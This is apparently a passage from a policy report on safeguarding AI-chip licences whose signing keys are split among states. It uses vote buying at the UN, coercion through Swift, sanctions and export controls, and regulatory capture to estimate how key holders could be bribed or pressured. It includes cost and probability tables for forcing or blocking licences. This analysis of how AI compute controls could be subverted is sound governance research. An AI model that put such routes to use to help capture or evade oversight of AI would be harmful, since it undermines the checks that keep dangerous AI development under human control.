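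The community split was the only remedy that freed anyone from a captured committee. Sun kept Steem, but users who objected got a working network without his votes. Ethereum's guide treats the same move as the last defence against a group with most of the stake. Users would adopt a version that removes the attackers' deposits, leaving the attackers with billions of dollars' worth of coins on a record nobody used. The guide acknowledges that some honest people would lose money when payments disappeared, and that others who had profited from the captured version would resist.

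### What carries over to chip keys

The Steem case is most relevant to who has physical custody of key shares. If several governments let one company host their signing equipment, that company, like the exchanges, could use votes that belong to others. An agreement would need to record which state owns each share, who can operate it, and who can replace the operator.

EOS and Steem also illustrate a risk in electing key holders. If a large group of states elected a smaller committee of holders, and each state could vote for as many candidates as there were seats, a bare majority could choose every holder. If each state could instead vote for only one candidate, a minority with about 43% of the votes could secure three of seven seats, enough to block action in a 5-of-7 system.

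Tornado Cash transactions got through because any one willing validator could include them. Chip licences would work the same way if any one holder could sign them. Under a 5-of-7 quorum, however, three holders who refuse to sign block a licence until one of them agrees, rather than briefly delaying it.

An inactivity leak for key holders would drop those who stopped responding and lower the quorum to match. This could end a deadlock, but if the holders split into two equal camps, each could treat the other as absent and claim to be the rightful signers. Ethereum's guide describes this outcome for a network divided in half, where both versions of the chain eventually become final.

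Key-holding states would be few and publicly known, unlike validators, who are numerous and often anonymous, so a limit of one seat per state would be easy to enforce. The limit would not stop allies from voting together. A chip agreement would also lack the open entry that reduced Lido's share, because nobody could join just by putting down a deposit. Validators mainly want to make money in a currency that would lose value if they were caught cheating, whereas a government seeking a military advantage has no such investment to protect.

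The largest difference is that copying the system, the last defence on a blockchain, would not free existing chips from captured keyholders. Hive's founders could copy Steem because its software and records cost almost nothing to duplicate and each user could choose which version to run. A chip whose public key is fixed in silicon will accept signatures only from the original key, no matter how many governments disown its holders. If firmware can change the key, the captured quorum would normally have to sign the change. States that wanted to leave would have to build new chips with a new key. Until those were ready, their existing machines would run only with the captured holders' permission.

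## Buying votes in international organisations

Anyone who needs reluctant key holders to complete a quorum may have to pay them, and what governments have paid for votes in international organisations gives some idea of the cost. Governments rarely admit to these deals, so researchers look for aid and loans that rise when a country's vote becomes useful and fall when it no longer is. Most of the evidence comes from the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise war, and from the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling.

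### What a Security Council seat earns

The UN Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and each can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot serve two terms in a row. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members.

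Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the American aid that each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years between 1946 and 2001. This comparison removes the effect of lasting features, such as a country's size, that might bring it both aid and seats. On average, American aid was 59% higher during membership. Aid from UN agencies was 8% higher, although the margin of error includes zero.

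The increase in aid was much larger in important years than in quiet ones. Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the quietest third, members received essentially no extra American aid, but in the busiest third their aid rose by nearly 170%. They estimated that a typical member received an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN, rising to $45 million and $8 million in important years, in 1990s dollars. The UN money came mainly through the children's agency UNICEF, which has always had an American director.

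The 170% figure depends heavily on countries that received no aid in some years. The method uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so Kuziemko and Werker entered $1 instead. A move from nothing to a modest grant then counts as an enormous increase. When they left out the years without aid, the rise in important years was about 40%. That is still statistically significant, but the price of a seat is much less certain than the 170% figure suggests.

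An elected seat on the UN Security Council also seems to make loans easier to get. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. In a given year, 34% of elected Council members had an IMF loan programme, compared with 28% of other countries. Allowing for lasting differences between countries reduces the gap to about four percentage points. Members' loans were no larger than other countries', but they came with fewer conditions. *Development aid and international politics* (2009), by the same researchers, found that members also got more World Bank projects, but not larger loans.

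Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland applied the same newspaper measure to IMF lending and, in contrast to the aid results, found no larger effect in important years. They suggest that the Fund's main shareholders want Council members to owe them a favour before a crucial vote. An IMF loan suits this purpose because the Fund pays it in instalments and can withhold the next one.

### Payment or shared interests

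Carter and Stone (2010), in their work on UN voting, point out that donors may not be buying votes but may prefer to help governments that agree with them. Kuziemko and Werker consider two other explanations that don't involve vote buying. A seat on the UN Security Council may draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country that is becoming more active in world affairs may win both aid and a seat.

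The timing of the aid counts against both explanations. American aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back almost at once. A country that had become better known or better connected should have kept some of the gain. Whether a country serves in a quiet or an important year is also largely a matter of luck. When Cameroon and Angola campaigned for seats, for instance, they could not have known that the United States would seek support for invading Iraq during their terms.

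None of this shows that a payment changed a vote. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and sponsors tend to withdraw resolutions they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, objects that the early studies measured only membership, so donors might have been rewarding countries for their prominence.

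Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, answered part of this objection by collecting 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions. Elected members received extra money only if they voted with the United States. Its allies received direct American aid, while politically distant countries received loans from the IMF and World Bank, where voters at home were less likely to notice the American role. When Tanzania joined the Council in 1975, its American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million. Bangladesh was less friendly. In 1979, during its term, its American aid fell, but its IMF loan commitments rose from zero to $85 million, and then to $400 million the next year.

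Some governments might have both voted with the United States and received more aid because they were moving closer to Washington for their own reasons. That explains the loans to distant countries less well, and more recent work weakens the explanation further. Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby (2026), in *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid*, found that both patterns depend on American domestic politics. Allies that voted with the United States got more direct aid only when the president's party controlled Congress. Non-allies that voted with it got more World Bank money only when an opposition party could obstruct the president. The balance of power in Congress is unlikely to change a recipient's needs or opinions, but it would change which way of paying for votes is easiest for a president.

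The same work casts doubt on the IMF as a substitute for aid. In a 2025 draft, Foncillas and colleagues noted that 78% of their observations included American aid but only 31% included an IMF programme, and that governments are unlikely to want IMF loans outside an economic crisis. They therefore tested only the World Bank.

These studies mostly describe an aid system that has since changed. *Divided Government and Multilateral Assistance*, published in Duck of Minerva, recounts that the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, but also provided Argentina with $20 billion to support President Javier Milei. The case shows that a president can still find large sums for a foreign government without an aid agency, though Argentina was not selling a Council vote.

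### Recruiting voters to the Whaling Commission

In the Whaling Commission, governments could add new voters as well as pay existing ones. Any country can join for a modest fee, each member has one vote, and no member has a veto. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority and minor ones a simple majority. In 1982 the Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which Japan wanted to end and the United States, the United Kingdom and France wanted to keep.

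Membership of the International Whaling Commission grew from 40 countries in 1991 to 70 in 2006. Many of the new members had no whaling industry, and some had no coast. Mongolia and Mali joined Japan's side, while landlocked or nearly landlocked European countries joined the anti-whaling side. By 2005, 25 of the members that received aid, about 65%, were voting with Japan. Britain led a drive to recruit countries opposed to whaling, but its critics did not accuse it of paying them.

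Donors stayed on the same side of the whaling dispute, so Dippel could separate payment for votes from general generosity. A hurricane or a new government might explain a rise in aid from every donor when a country joined Japan's side, but whaling would better explain a rise from Japan and a fall from Japan's opponents, which is what Dippel found. Japanese aid did not rise before a country joined the pro-whaling side. It was about $9 per inhabitant higher one year after the country joined and $18 higher after two years, and it stayed at that level.

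The evidence that Japan's opponents punished these countries is weaker. Aid to them had begun to fall three or four years before the switch, so Japan may have found it easier to recruit countries that other donors were already abandoning. When Dippel allowed for this earlier decline, the apparent punishment disappeared in the full sample but remained in a smaller sample of countries that were already members.

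*Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolsak, 2007) examined the link between whaling votes and Japanese aid before Dippel did. Dippel reran that analysis and a similar one, comparing each country with itself over time, and neither result held. Dippel's own result depends heavily on a few small Caribbean islands, and many countries joined too late for the data to show what happened afterwards. A government might also have turned towards Japan for reasons unrelated to whaling, although the result held when Dippel controlled for trade and for agreement in the General Assembly.

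Small countries are cheap to recruit this way. For an island with 100,000 people, $18 per inhabitant comes to $1.8 million a year. Ten such islands would cost about as much as one developing country's seat on the Security Council in an average year, and each would have the same vote in the Commission as the United States.

The effect of the new votes depended on the majority required. In 2006, Japan's side passed its first pro-whaling proposal, a declaration that needed only a simple majority, but the side never came close to the two-thirds needed to lift the moratorium. Suppose a body has 30 members against a proposal and 10 in favour. Supporters need 21 recruits for a simple majority but 50 for two-thirds, and each recruit on the other side raises the two-thirds requirement by two more. They need only six recruits to stop their opponents from reaching two-thirds.

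A key council would presumably choose its members rather than admit anyone who paid a fee, so this method would work only on whoever controlled admission. Money may also help a state gain admission, since *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states that give more aid are more likely to be elected to the Security Council. A rich government might therefore find it easier to obtain its own seat than to buy existing members' votes.

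### Influence from China

For China, the argument relies more on reasoning than on measured payments for votes. Foncillas and colleagues expect the Chinese government to have less need to hide such payments than an American president, who faces an opposition party and a critical public. But China may still need to hide them to protect the recipient. The Indian public, for example, is suspicious of loans from China but has objected less to loans from the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies*, a JOP Blog post by the 2021 study's researchers, suggests that a wish for such indirect channels may partly explain why China has invested in its own international organisations.

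A government that wants a vote on a key council might pay for it through a development bank loan, which would not look like aid from that government. An agreement that required holders to declare only direct aid from one another would miss the loan.

### Why buyers pay for seats with little power

The United States seems to have paid elected members of the Security Council, and to have paid them more when the Council mattered more, even though the voting rules alone give those members little power. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each permanent member 19.6% of the voting power and each elected member less than 0.2%.

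One reason to buy more votes than needed is that the buyer still wins if one seller backs out. Another is that unanimity itself has value. Dreher, Lang and colleagues cite evidence that unanimous resolutions raise American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A buyer may also pay a member not to block. China abstained instead of using its veto when the UN Security Council authorised force against Iraq in November 1990. According to an American congressman, the United States released a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards.

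Unanimity would be worth much less among key holders than on the UN Security Council, because a sixth signature adds nothing when a chip needs only five. But each key holder would be far more likely to decide the result than an elected Council member. In a 5-of-7 system with equal holders, each has a seventh of the voting power, or about 14%. If the price of a vote rises with the voter's power as well as with the importance of the decision, a key holder could ask for much more than an elected Council member.

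A Council member has only two years to sell its vote, and the buyer has little reason to keep paying afterwards. If seats were permanent, payments might continue year after year, as Japan's did. Short terms make a buyer start again with each new holder, but they also give each holder less time to benefit from a reputation for honesty.

### Open and secret ballots

A vote buyer wants to know that the seller voted as agreed, which is easy to check in the Security Council and the Whaling Commission because both vote openly. From the mid-1980s, American law required the State Department to report how countries voted at the UN on issues important to the United States, and USAID to consider those votes when giving aid.

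A secret ballot would let a holder take the money and vote the other way, but it might also help the buyer. Japan, the suspected buyer in the Whaling Commission, proposed secret ballots at every meeting from 2001 to 2006. Dippel's explanation is that most of the countries that voted for whaling had little public support for it, according to an opinion poll. Secrecy would have made it harder for Japan to check how those governments voted, but it would also have protected them from their own citizens, whose disapproval might otherwise have led them to ask for a higher price.

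Open voting therefore helps citizens and allies as well as buyers. American presidents apparently take trouble to hide some payments, which suggests that public disapproval has an effect. However, an open ballot shows only the vote, and citizens also need to see the payments. Open voting also lets a powerful state more easily threaten holders who vote against its wishes.

On a key council, secrecy would do little to stop someone from buying signatures. A holder could send the buyer its piece of the threshold signature as proof. The buyer could also promise to pay only if a valid licence appeared. If five holders had sold their signatures and the other two were certain to refuse, a valid licence would prove that all five had delivered.

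Refusals are harder to check than signatures. If signatures are secret and a licence fails, a buyer who paid three holders to refuse cannot tell whether one of them signed and an unpaid holder refused instead. Secrecy might therefore discourage some buyers from paying for refusals, but it would also hide wrongful signing from everyone who could punish it. Naming the signers seems better, especially if holders must also disclose the aid and loans they receive.

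### The cheapest purchase in a 5-of-7 council

Suppose the seven holders, A to G, would vote against their own judgement, whether by signing a forbidden licence or by refusing a permitted one, for $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $50 million, $80 million, $200 million and $500 million respectively. A buyer who knows these prices buys the cheapest votes first and stops once it has enough.

| Buyer's position | Cost of a wrongful signature | Cost of blocking a licence |
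|---|---|---|
| Has no seat | $190 million (A to E) | $60 million (A to C) |
| Is holder G | $110 million (A to D) | $30 million (A and B) |
| Is holder G, and F always follows G | $60 million (A to C) | $10 million (A) |

The expensive holders don't affect the price unless the buyer needs them. If F and G each asked for $10 billion, a buyer without a seat would still pay $190 million for five signatures. At F's original price of $200 million, raising the quorum to six would increase the cost of a wrongful signature to $390 million. But a buyer could then block a licence by paying two holders only $30 million in total to refuse.

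These are the lowest possible totals. If the holders know one another's prices, any of the cheapest five can hold out for almost $200 million, because the buyer's only alternatives are F and G. Five signatures could then cost nearly $1 billion. By the same reasoning, three refusals could cost almost $50 million each, or nearly $150 million in all.

A rival buyer can also change how many votes are worth buying. Dippel draws on a 1996 model by Groseclose and Snyder in which one side pays first and its rival can then make counter-offers. Suppose the seven holders don't mind which way they vote, and the rival would spend up to $60 million to prevent a wrongful signature. If the first buyer pays only the five holders needed to sign, the rival has to win back just one, so each of the five must receive $60 million, for a total of $300 million. If the buyer pays all seven, the rival must win back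 three and can offer each only $20 million, so the buyer needs to spend only $140 million. Paying all seven would also be cheaper for a buyer who wants to block a signature. The rival would then have to win back five holders, so the buyer could pay each of the seven $12 million, or $84 million in total, instead of paying three holders $60 million each, or $180 million.

Blocking licences can cost more than buying a wrongful signature if the block has to last. If licences run for three months and holders charge for every refusal, a buyer who holds no seat and faces no rival would pay $240 million to block a chip's licences for a year, compared with $190 million for one wrongful signature. If that signature approves a lasting change to the chips' rules, the buyer may never have to pay again.

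If each vote cost about $53 million, the Security Council figure per member for important years, including UN aid, five votes would cost $265 million and three would cost $159 million. Either sum would be trivial to a government that expected to gain $100 billion. But votes for a forbidden AI licence could cost far more, because the licence might endanger the seller too. The Council figures also come only from developing countries, and Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found the effect on IMF lending only in low- and middle-income countries. If three of the seven holders were too rich to buy, nobody could buy the five signatures needed for a licence, but the other four holders could still sell the three refusals needed to block one.

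## Coercion of key holders by a great power

A key holder too rich to bribe may still give in to a threat. A briber has to pay every holder that agrees, while a coercer uses resources mainly when it has to carry out a threat against a holder that resists. A great power with a convincing threat can therefore make it against every other holder at once.

### Weaponised interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how states can make such threats through the networks that carry the world's money, goods and information. Some points in these networks, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest. New users join where others already are, and leaving makes little sense unless many leave together. Companies create hubs to save money, but a government with authority over one can use it against other countries. It can read the information that passes through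 the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence more broadly, to cover any use of a network position to gain a bargaining advantage.

The theory applies only if the network has a hub, the state has legal or physical authority over that hub, and the state's own laws and agencies let it use that authority. The oil market, for example, has no hub because it has so many buyers and sellers. The United States could collect huge amounts of internet traffic, but it had no law to make its technology companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests. If a hub falls under several jurisdictions, their governments may have to act together.

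Farrell and Newman were answering liberal theorists of globalisation, who are more optimistic. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accept that the United States looks like a hub at first sight, but they expect dependence to run in both directions and rival hubs to reduce the imbalance over time. Nye also argues that states with entangled economies hesitate to attack one another because they would hurt themselves. Farrell and Newman reply that the most important networks have become more centralised. Their evidence is two case histories, which they offer as a test of whether the theory is plausible. The cases can show that this kind of coercion happens, but not how often it works.

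A licence system for chips would be a central point of control by design, since no controlled chip could run for long without it. If the key is split among holders in several jurisdictions, a state that wants to cut off a rival needs help from other holders. This protection depends on those holders' ability to refuse. The closest precedent is SWIFT, a banking cooperative based near Brussels.

### Swift in 2012

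Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the messages in which banks instruct one another to make payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a messaging system owned by one New York bank. They put its headquarters in Belgium to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. According to Swift, it has about 2,400 shareholders, all financial institutions, which elect a board of 25 directors. The central banks of the G-10 group of rich countries oversee it, led by Belgium's.

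The United States first used Swift for surveillance. Swift had refused in 1992 when an international anti-money-laundering body asked for its records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them, and Swift found this hard to resist because it kept a copy in Virginia. European politicians protested when the programme became public, but the EU accepted it as long as the Americans shared what they found.

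The move to cut Iran off from Swift began with a private campaign. On 30 January 2012, United Against Nuclear Iran, an American pressure group, wrote to Swift accusing it of helping Iran to finance nuclear weapons. On 2 February, a US Senate committee adopted text that would have let the government sanction Swift itself. On 15 March, Swift announced that the EU had prohibited it from serving sanctioned Iranian banks and that it would disconnect them two days later (Swift 2012). As a Belgian company, Swift had to obey. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, said the decision "forces Swift to take action".

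The American threat became law only in August, after Swift had complied. The U.S. Code's *Title 22* lets the president sanction anyone who knowingly provides such messaging to Iran's central bank or certain other Iranian banks. It exempts a provider that has already cut them off because its own country's law requires it. The pressure in 2012 therefore worked through European governments, which had their own worries about Iran and gave Swift a legally binding order. Farrell and Newman think the EU was unlikely to act without American pressure, and that the United States might have struggled against united European opposition.

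### Swift in 2018

Six years later, the United States got its way despite European opposition. Swift had reconnected many Iranian banks in 2016 under an international nuclear agreement. On 8 May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the agreement, and the Treasury warned that sanctions on financial messaging would return in November. The EU wanted to save the agreement. According to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018), it tried to stop Swift from obeying by using its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions.

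The exemption in the American law no longer protected Swift, because European law no longer required the cut-off. In *SWIFT Sanctions*, a memo in favour of pressing Swift, Dubowitz (2018) argued that the Treasury could sanction the banks represented on Swift's board, or Swift's own officials, instead of the cooperative, without interrupting a service that American banks also depend on.

The sanctions returned on 5 November. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, told messaging providers to drop the listed banks or risk penalties (*How will the re-imposition of sanctions on November 5, 2018*, 2018). Swift suspended some Iranian banks the same day. It called the step "regrettable" and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system (Inquirer Business, *US sanctions*, 2018). It avoided admitting that it was obeying American sanctions, which the blocking statute was meant to forbid.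 Later that week, the US Treasury secretary said that Swift would also drop Iran's central bank (JNS, *SWIFT to disconnect from Central Bank of Iran as renewed sanctions*, 2018).

Having owners in many countries gave Swift little protection, because the United States did not need to win over a majority of them. Threatening the directors' banks was enough, since a large international bank can hardly do without access to the American financial system. The threat worked even though Swift's hub was in Europe and European governments objected. Holders of chip keys would also depend on networks outside their agreement, so dividing the key evenly among seven states would not make them equally able to refuse a great power's demands.

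Swift lists the Bank of Russia as a member of its Oversight Forum, where central banks share information, but membership did not prevent EU rules from making Swift disconnect designated Russian banks in March 2022. A chip agreement that gave some states a seat on an advisory council, but no key, would leave them just as exposed to being cut off.

### Sanctions on judges

A great power can also threaten the people who cast the votes. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that allowed the United States to freeze the assets of Court officials and bar them from the country. By the end of the year, the United States had sanctioned the prosecutor, both deputy prosecutors and eight judges. It sanctioned two of those judges on 18 December, three days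 after they joined a majority in rejecting an Israeli appeal.

The sanctions affected the judges' daily lives because banks and online services outside the United States also avoid people on the American sanctions list. The Court still kept the warrant in force through 2025, and it began to replace its Microsoft software with a German alternative.

Key holders might be less able to resist sanctions than the Court's judges, who serve nine-year terms, generally cannot stand again, and take no instructions from their governments. A government that wanted to end sanctions on its signing official could replace that official or order them to comply.

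### Threats before the shipping vote

The United States had more success at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. The dispute was over the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to charge large ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Each of the IMO's 176 members has one vote (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026). In April 2025, American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the plan, but 63 delegations still endorsed it.

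The threats then became more specific. In August, four members of Trump's cabinet rejected the plan in the Commerce Department's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. On 10 October, four days before the decisive session, three of them issued another statement. S&P Global reported that supporters of the plan could now face port fees or bans, visa restrictions, sanctions, or penalties tied to American government contracts. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) cites European Commission officials who said the Americans had also threatened negotiators personally.

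More than 100 countries had been ready to approve the plan before this campaign, according to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. On 17 October, members instead voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. Some of the 57 had supported the plan in April, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025), and many had not declared a position, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

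Nobody can tell how many of those votes the threats produced. Oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose a charge on fossil fuels, and other governments had doubts about the cost. But the voting rules favoured opponents. Adoption needed two thirds of the votes, so if the same 106 countries had voted on the plan itself, supporters would have needed 71 votes and opponents only 36. Postponement also let nervous governments delay the plan without voting against it, and IMO (2025) recorded the result as an adjournment during which members would keep working towards consensus.

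States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can also overturn a shipping vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive. A coercer that loses the vote can therefore still press the few countries with the largest ship registries. In a chip agreement, any appeal or confirmation stage with its own voting weights would need the same scrutiny as the first vote.

The plan came through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact despite American pressure (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). In December, however, delegates approved a compromise text that weakened the measures (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026), and on 4 December they put off adoption again (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping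 emissions*, 2026). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) argues that most countries still backed the core design but a handful prevented agreement. Talks will continue in 2027.

### Machines from the Netherlands, metals from China

Governments have already used the chip supply chain for this kind of pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. American officials began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop ASML from shipping one to China, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse the next year. In January 2023, the Netherlands agreed with the United States and Japan to restrict exports of some less advanced machines as well, and the Dutch rules took effect that September.

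The United States could also apply pressure through its export rules, which cover some foreign products that contain American parts. In October 2023 it removed the minimum share of American parts needed for the rules to cover certain chip-printing machines, so ASML could expect American restrictions on some sales even if its own government allowed them. Like Swift in 2012, though, ASML received its instructions mainly from its own authorities. The Dutch government cited its own security interests, so it is hard to say how much it yielded to American pressure and how much it agreed with the restrictions.

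China can use the same method. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Some car factories in the United States and elsewhere stopped production for lack of magnets. Under a truce that summer, China eased the supply of rare earths and the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software.

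On 9 October 2025, China announced that it would also control some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, a rule much like the American ones. Three weeks later, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The United States, the main coercer in the Swift and shipping cases, thus made concessions to a rival that controlled a chokepoint of its own.

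### One order to one company

A government can move faster still against a company in its own jurisdiction. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the order shut the models down worldwide because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality at scale.

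According to Lawfare, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and its legal authority to do so was uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's directive treated using a model as something export law could control. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export regulations are a strained fit. Ten days earlier, an executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. But the directive carried criminal penalties, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, so a company that doubted its legality had good reason to comply before contesting it.

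Two weeks after the order, the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). A later Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), dates the return of both models to 1 July.

A chip that needs a new licence every week would need at least two in nineteen days. If companies in one country hosted the signing equipment of three holders in a 5-of-7 system, that country's government could block every licence by ordering those companies to stop, without threatening the three governments that hold the keys. Forcing the companies to produce a signature would be harder if the key shares were in hardware that only the holders could activate.

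### Where a holder is exposed

The cases suggest several ways to press a key holder, some of which bypass its government.

| Point of pressure | What the coercer can threaten | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Frozen assets, travel bans, loss of online accounts | Criminal Court; reported threats at the shipping talks |
| Banks | Exclusion from the American financial system | Swift, 2018 |
| Hosting and software | An order to stop service or hand over data | Anthropic, 2026; Swift's records in Virginia |
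| Chip supply | Refusal of export licences for chips, tools or materials | ASML; rare earths |
| Trade | Port fees, tariffs, lost government contracts | Shipping vote |
| Security guarantees | Withdrawal of troops or protection | None in these cases |

Security guarantees may give a great power its strongest leverage over key holders, but this leverage is also the hardest to study. A government that relies on another for its defence may vote the way it thinks its protector wants, even if no one has threatened it. There would then be no record of coercion, and the government could sincerely say that it had decided for itself.

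Hosting can serve the panopticon effect as well as the chokepoint effect. A state that can read the holders' messages may learn which of them are wavering over a licence, and so which to threaten. Hosting each holder separately in its own country would remove this advantage and make a single shutdown order less effective, but it would not reduce pressure applied through banks or military protection.

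### Forcing a signature or preventing one

Suppose a great power holds one of seven keys and threatens the other six holders. In a 5-of-7 system, the great power must coerce four of them to get a forbidden licence approved, but only two to block a permitted one. If each holder is equally likely to give way, independently of the others, the great power's chances of success are as follows.

| System | Chance that one holder gives way | Forces a signature | Blocks a licence |
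|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| 5-of-7 | 30% | 7% | 58% |
| 6-of-7 | 30% | 1% | 88% |
| 4-of-7 | 50% | 66% | 66% |
| 5-of-7 | 50% | 34% | 89% |
| 6-of-7 | 50% | 11% | 98% |

Raising the quorum protects well against a forced signature, but makes it almost certain that a coercer can block signing. This assumes that holders give way independently, and those that depend on the same protector may give way together.

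Blocking also appeals to a coercer because a refusal is hard to prove wrongful, while a forced signature may leave evidence of something forbidden. A standing threat can also cost less than bribery. A holder selling refusals may want money at every renewal, but one that fears sanctions may keep refusing as long as it believes the threat.

Secret signatures would make it harder for a great power to enforce a block, just as they make refusals harder to buy. If it ordered two holders to refuse and a valid licence appeared anyway, it could not tell which of them had disobeyed, and would have to punish both or neither. The Criminal Court's judges lacked this protection because their votes were public. A compromise might be to record the signers' names under seal and open the record only if an investigation found that a licence broke the agreement.

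### What limits a coercer

Overuse is one limit on such coercion, because the more often a state exploits a hub, the more reason others have to leave it. Farrell and Newman note that an American decision to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers pushed China towards making its own chips. After the 2018 dispute over Iran, Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels that the United States could not control. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) makes a similar point about the June order, which gave foreign customers a reason not to build on American AI.

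But building a substitute is slow. Dubowitz, who wanted more pressure on Swift, observed in 2018 that no credible alternative had appeared since Iran was first cut off, and that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had little enthusiasm for creating one. He still warned against using the threat in temporary political crises. Drezner argues that the United States would be most likely to lose its position if its allies left. Farrell and Newman agree, because European allies control important hubs or could build their own.

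A great power that coerced key holders would have the advantage at first, because states that wanted to leave the system might have to replace their chips, which would take time. Those states would have strong reason to make their next generation of chips without licences, but a government that cared mainly about the next few years of AI development might accept the eventual loss of the system.

Holders can also resist together, and the number needed again depends on whether the coercer wants to force a signature or block one. In a 5-of-7 system, three holders who keep refusing to sign are enough to prevent a forced signature. If the great power is itself a holder and refuses to sign, five of the other six must sign despite the pressure to defeat the block. The shipping talks suggest that such unity is fragile. Sixty-three delegations defied a vague threat in April 2025, but the supporters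 lost a procedural vote six months later, after the penalties had become specific.

The EU's blocking statute failed for a different reason. It forbade companies to obey American sanctions, but they feared a European penalty less than losing access to American banks. A pact among key holders would have to reduce the harm a holder suffers for resisting. If a great power imposed $3 billion of damage on one of six holders, the six could share it at $500 million each. Sharing would not help if all six suffered the same damage, but the great power would then have to carry out six threats, break relations with all six holders and perhaps face retaliation from each.

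Nuclear weapons make a key holder harder to threaten with force, but they do not protect its banks from sanctions. When Western governments considered cutting Russia off from Swift after the 2014 crisis in Ukraine, Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev threatened a response "without limits". They did not do so then, but they cut off designated Russian banks in 2022. This hurt Russia but did not make it withdraw from Ukraine. A great power might likewise be able to punish a nuclear-armed key holder without getting its signature.

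China did better than Russia because it could retaliate. A holder may therefore be best protected if it controls something the coercer needs and has enough military strength to do without a protector. Few countries have both. If a council included two or three of them, they could prevent or hinder a forced signature, but they could not supply the five signatures needed to overcome a block.

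## Capture of key-holding bodies by chipmakers and AI developers

An industry can capture a key-holding body without bribing or threatening any of the holders. Chipmakers and AI developers would know more about the machines than the holders did, and would care more about each licence than almost anyone else. Holders in a captured body may even believe they are doing their job.

### What counts as capture

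The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state has powers that companies lack, such as the power to keep out competitors. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new major airline since its creation in 1938. The public rarely resists, because a few companies share the gains while the costs are spread across many people. If a licensing rule earned one AI developer $1 billion a year and cost each of a billion users $2, the users would lose twice what the developer gained, but each would have too little at stake to lobby against the rule.

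*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models how a company might pay a regulatory agency to withhold information. A legislature relies on the agency for evidence about the company, which the agency can hide but not invent. The company will pay for silence up to the amount it would lose from disclosure. Some of that money is wasted because cash bribes are illegal and substitutes such as future jobs are inefficient. To keep the agency honest, the legislature must offer it at least as much for reporting evidence as the company could give it for staying silent.

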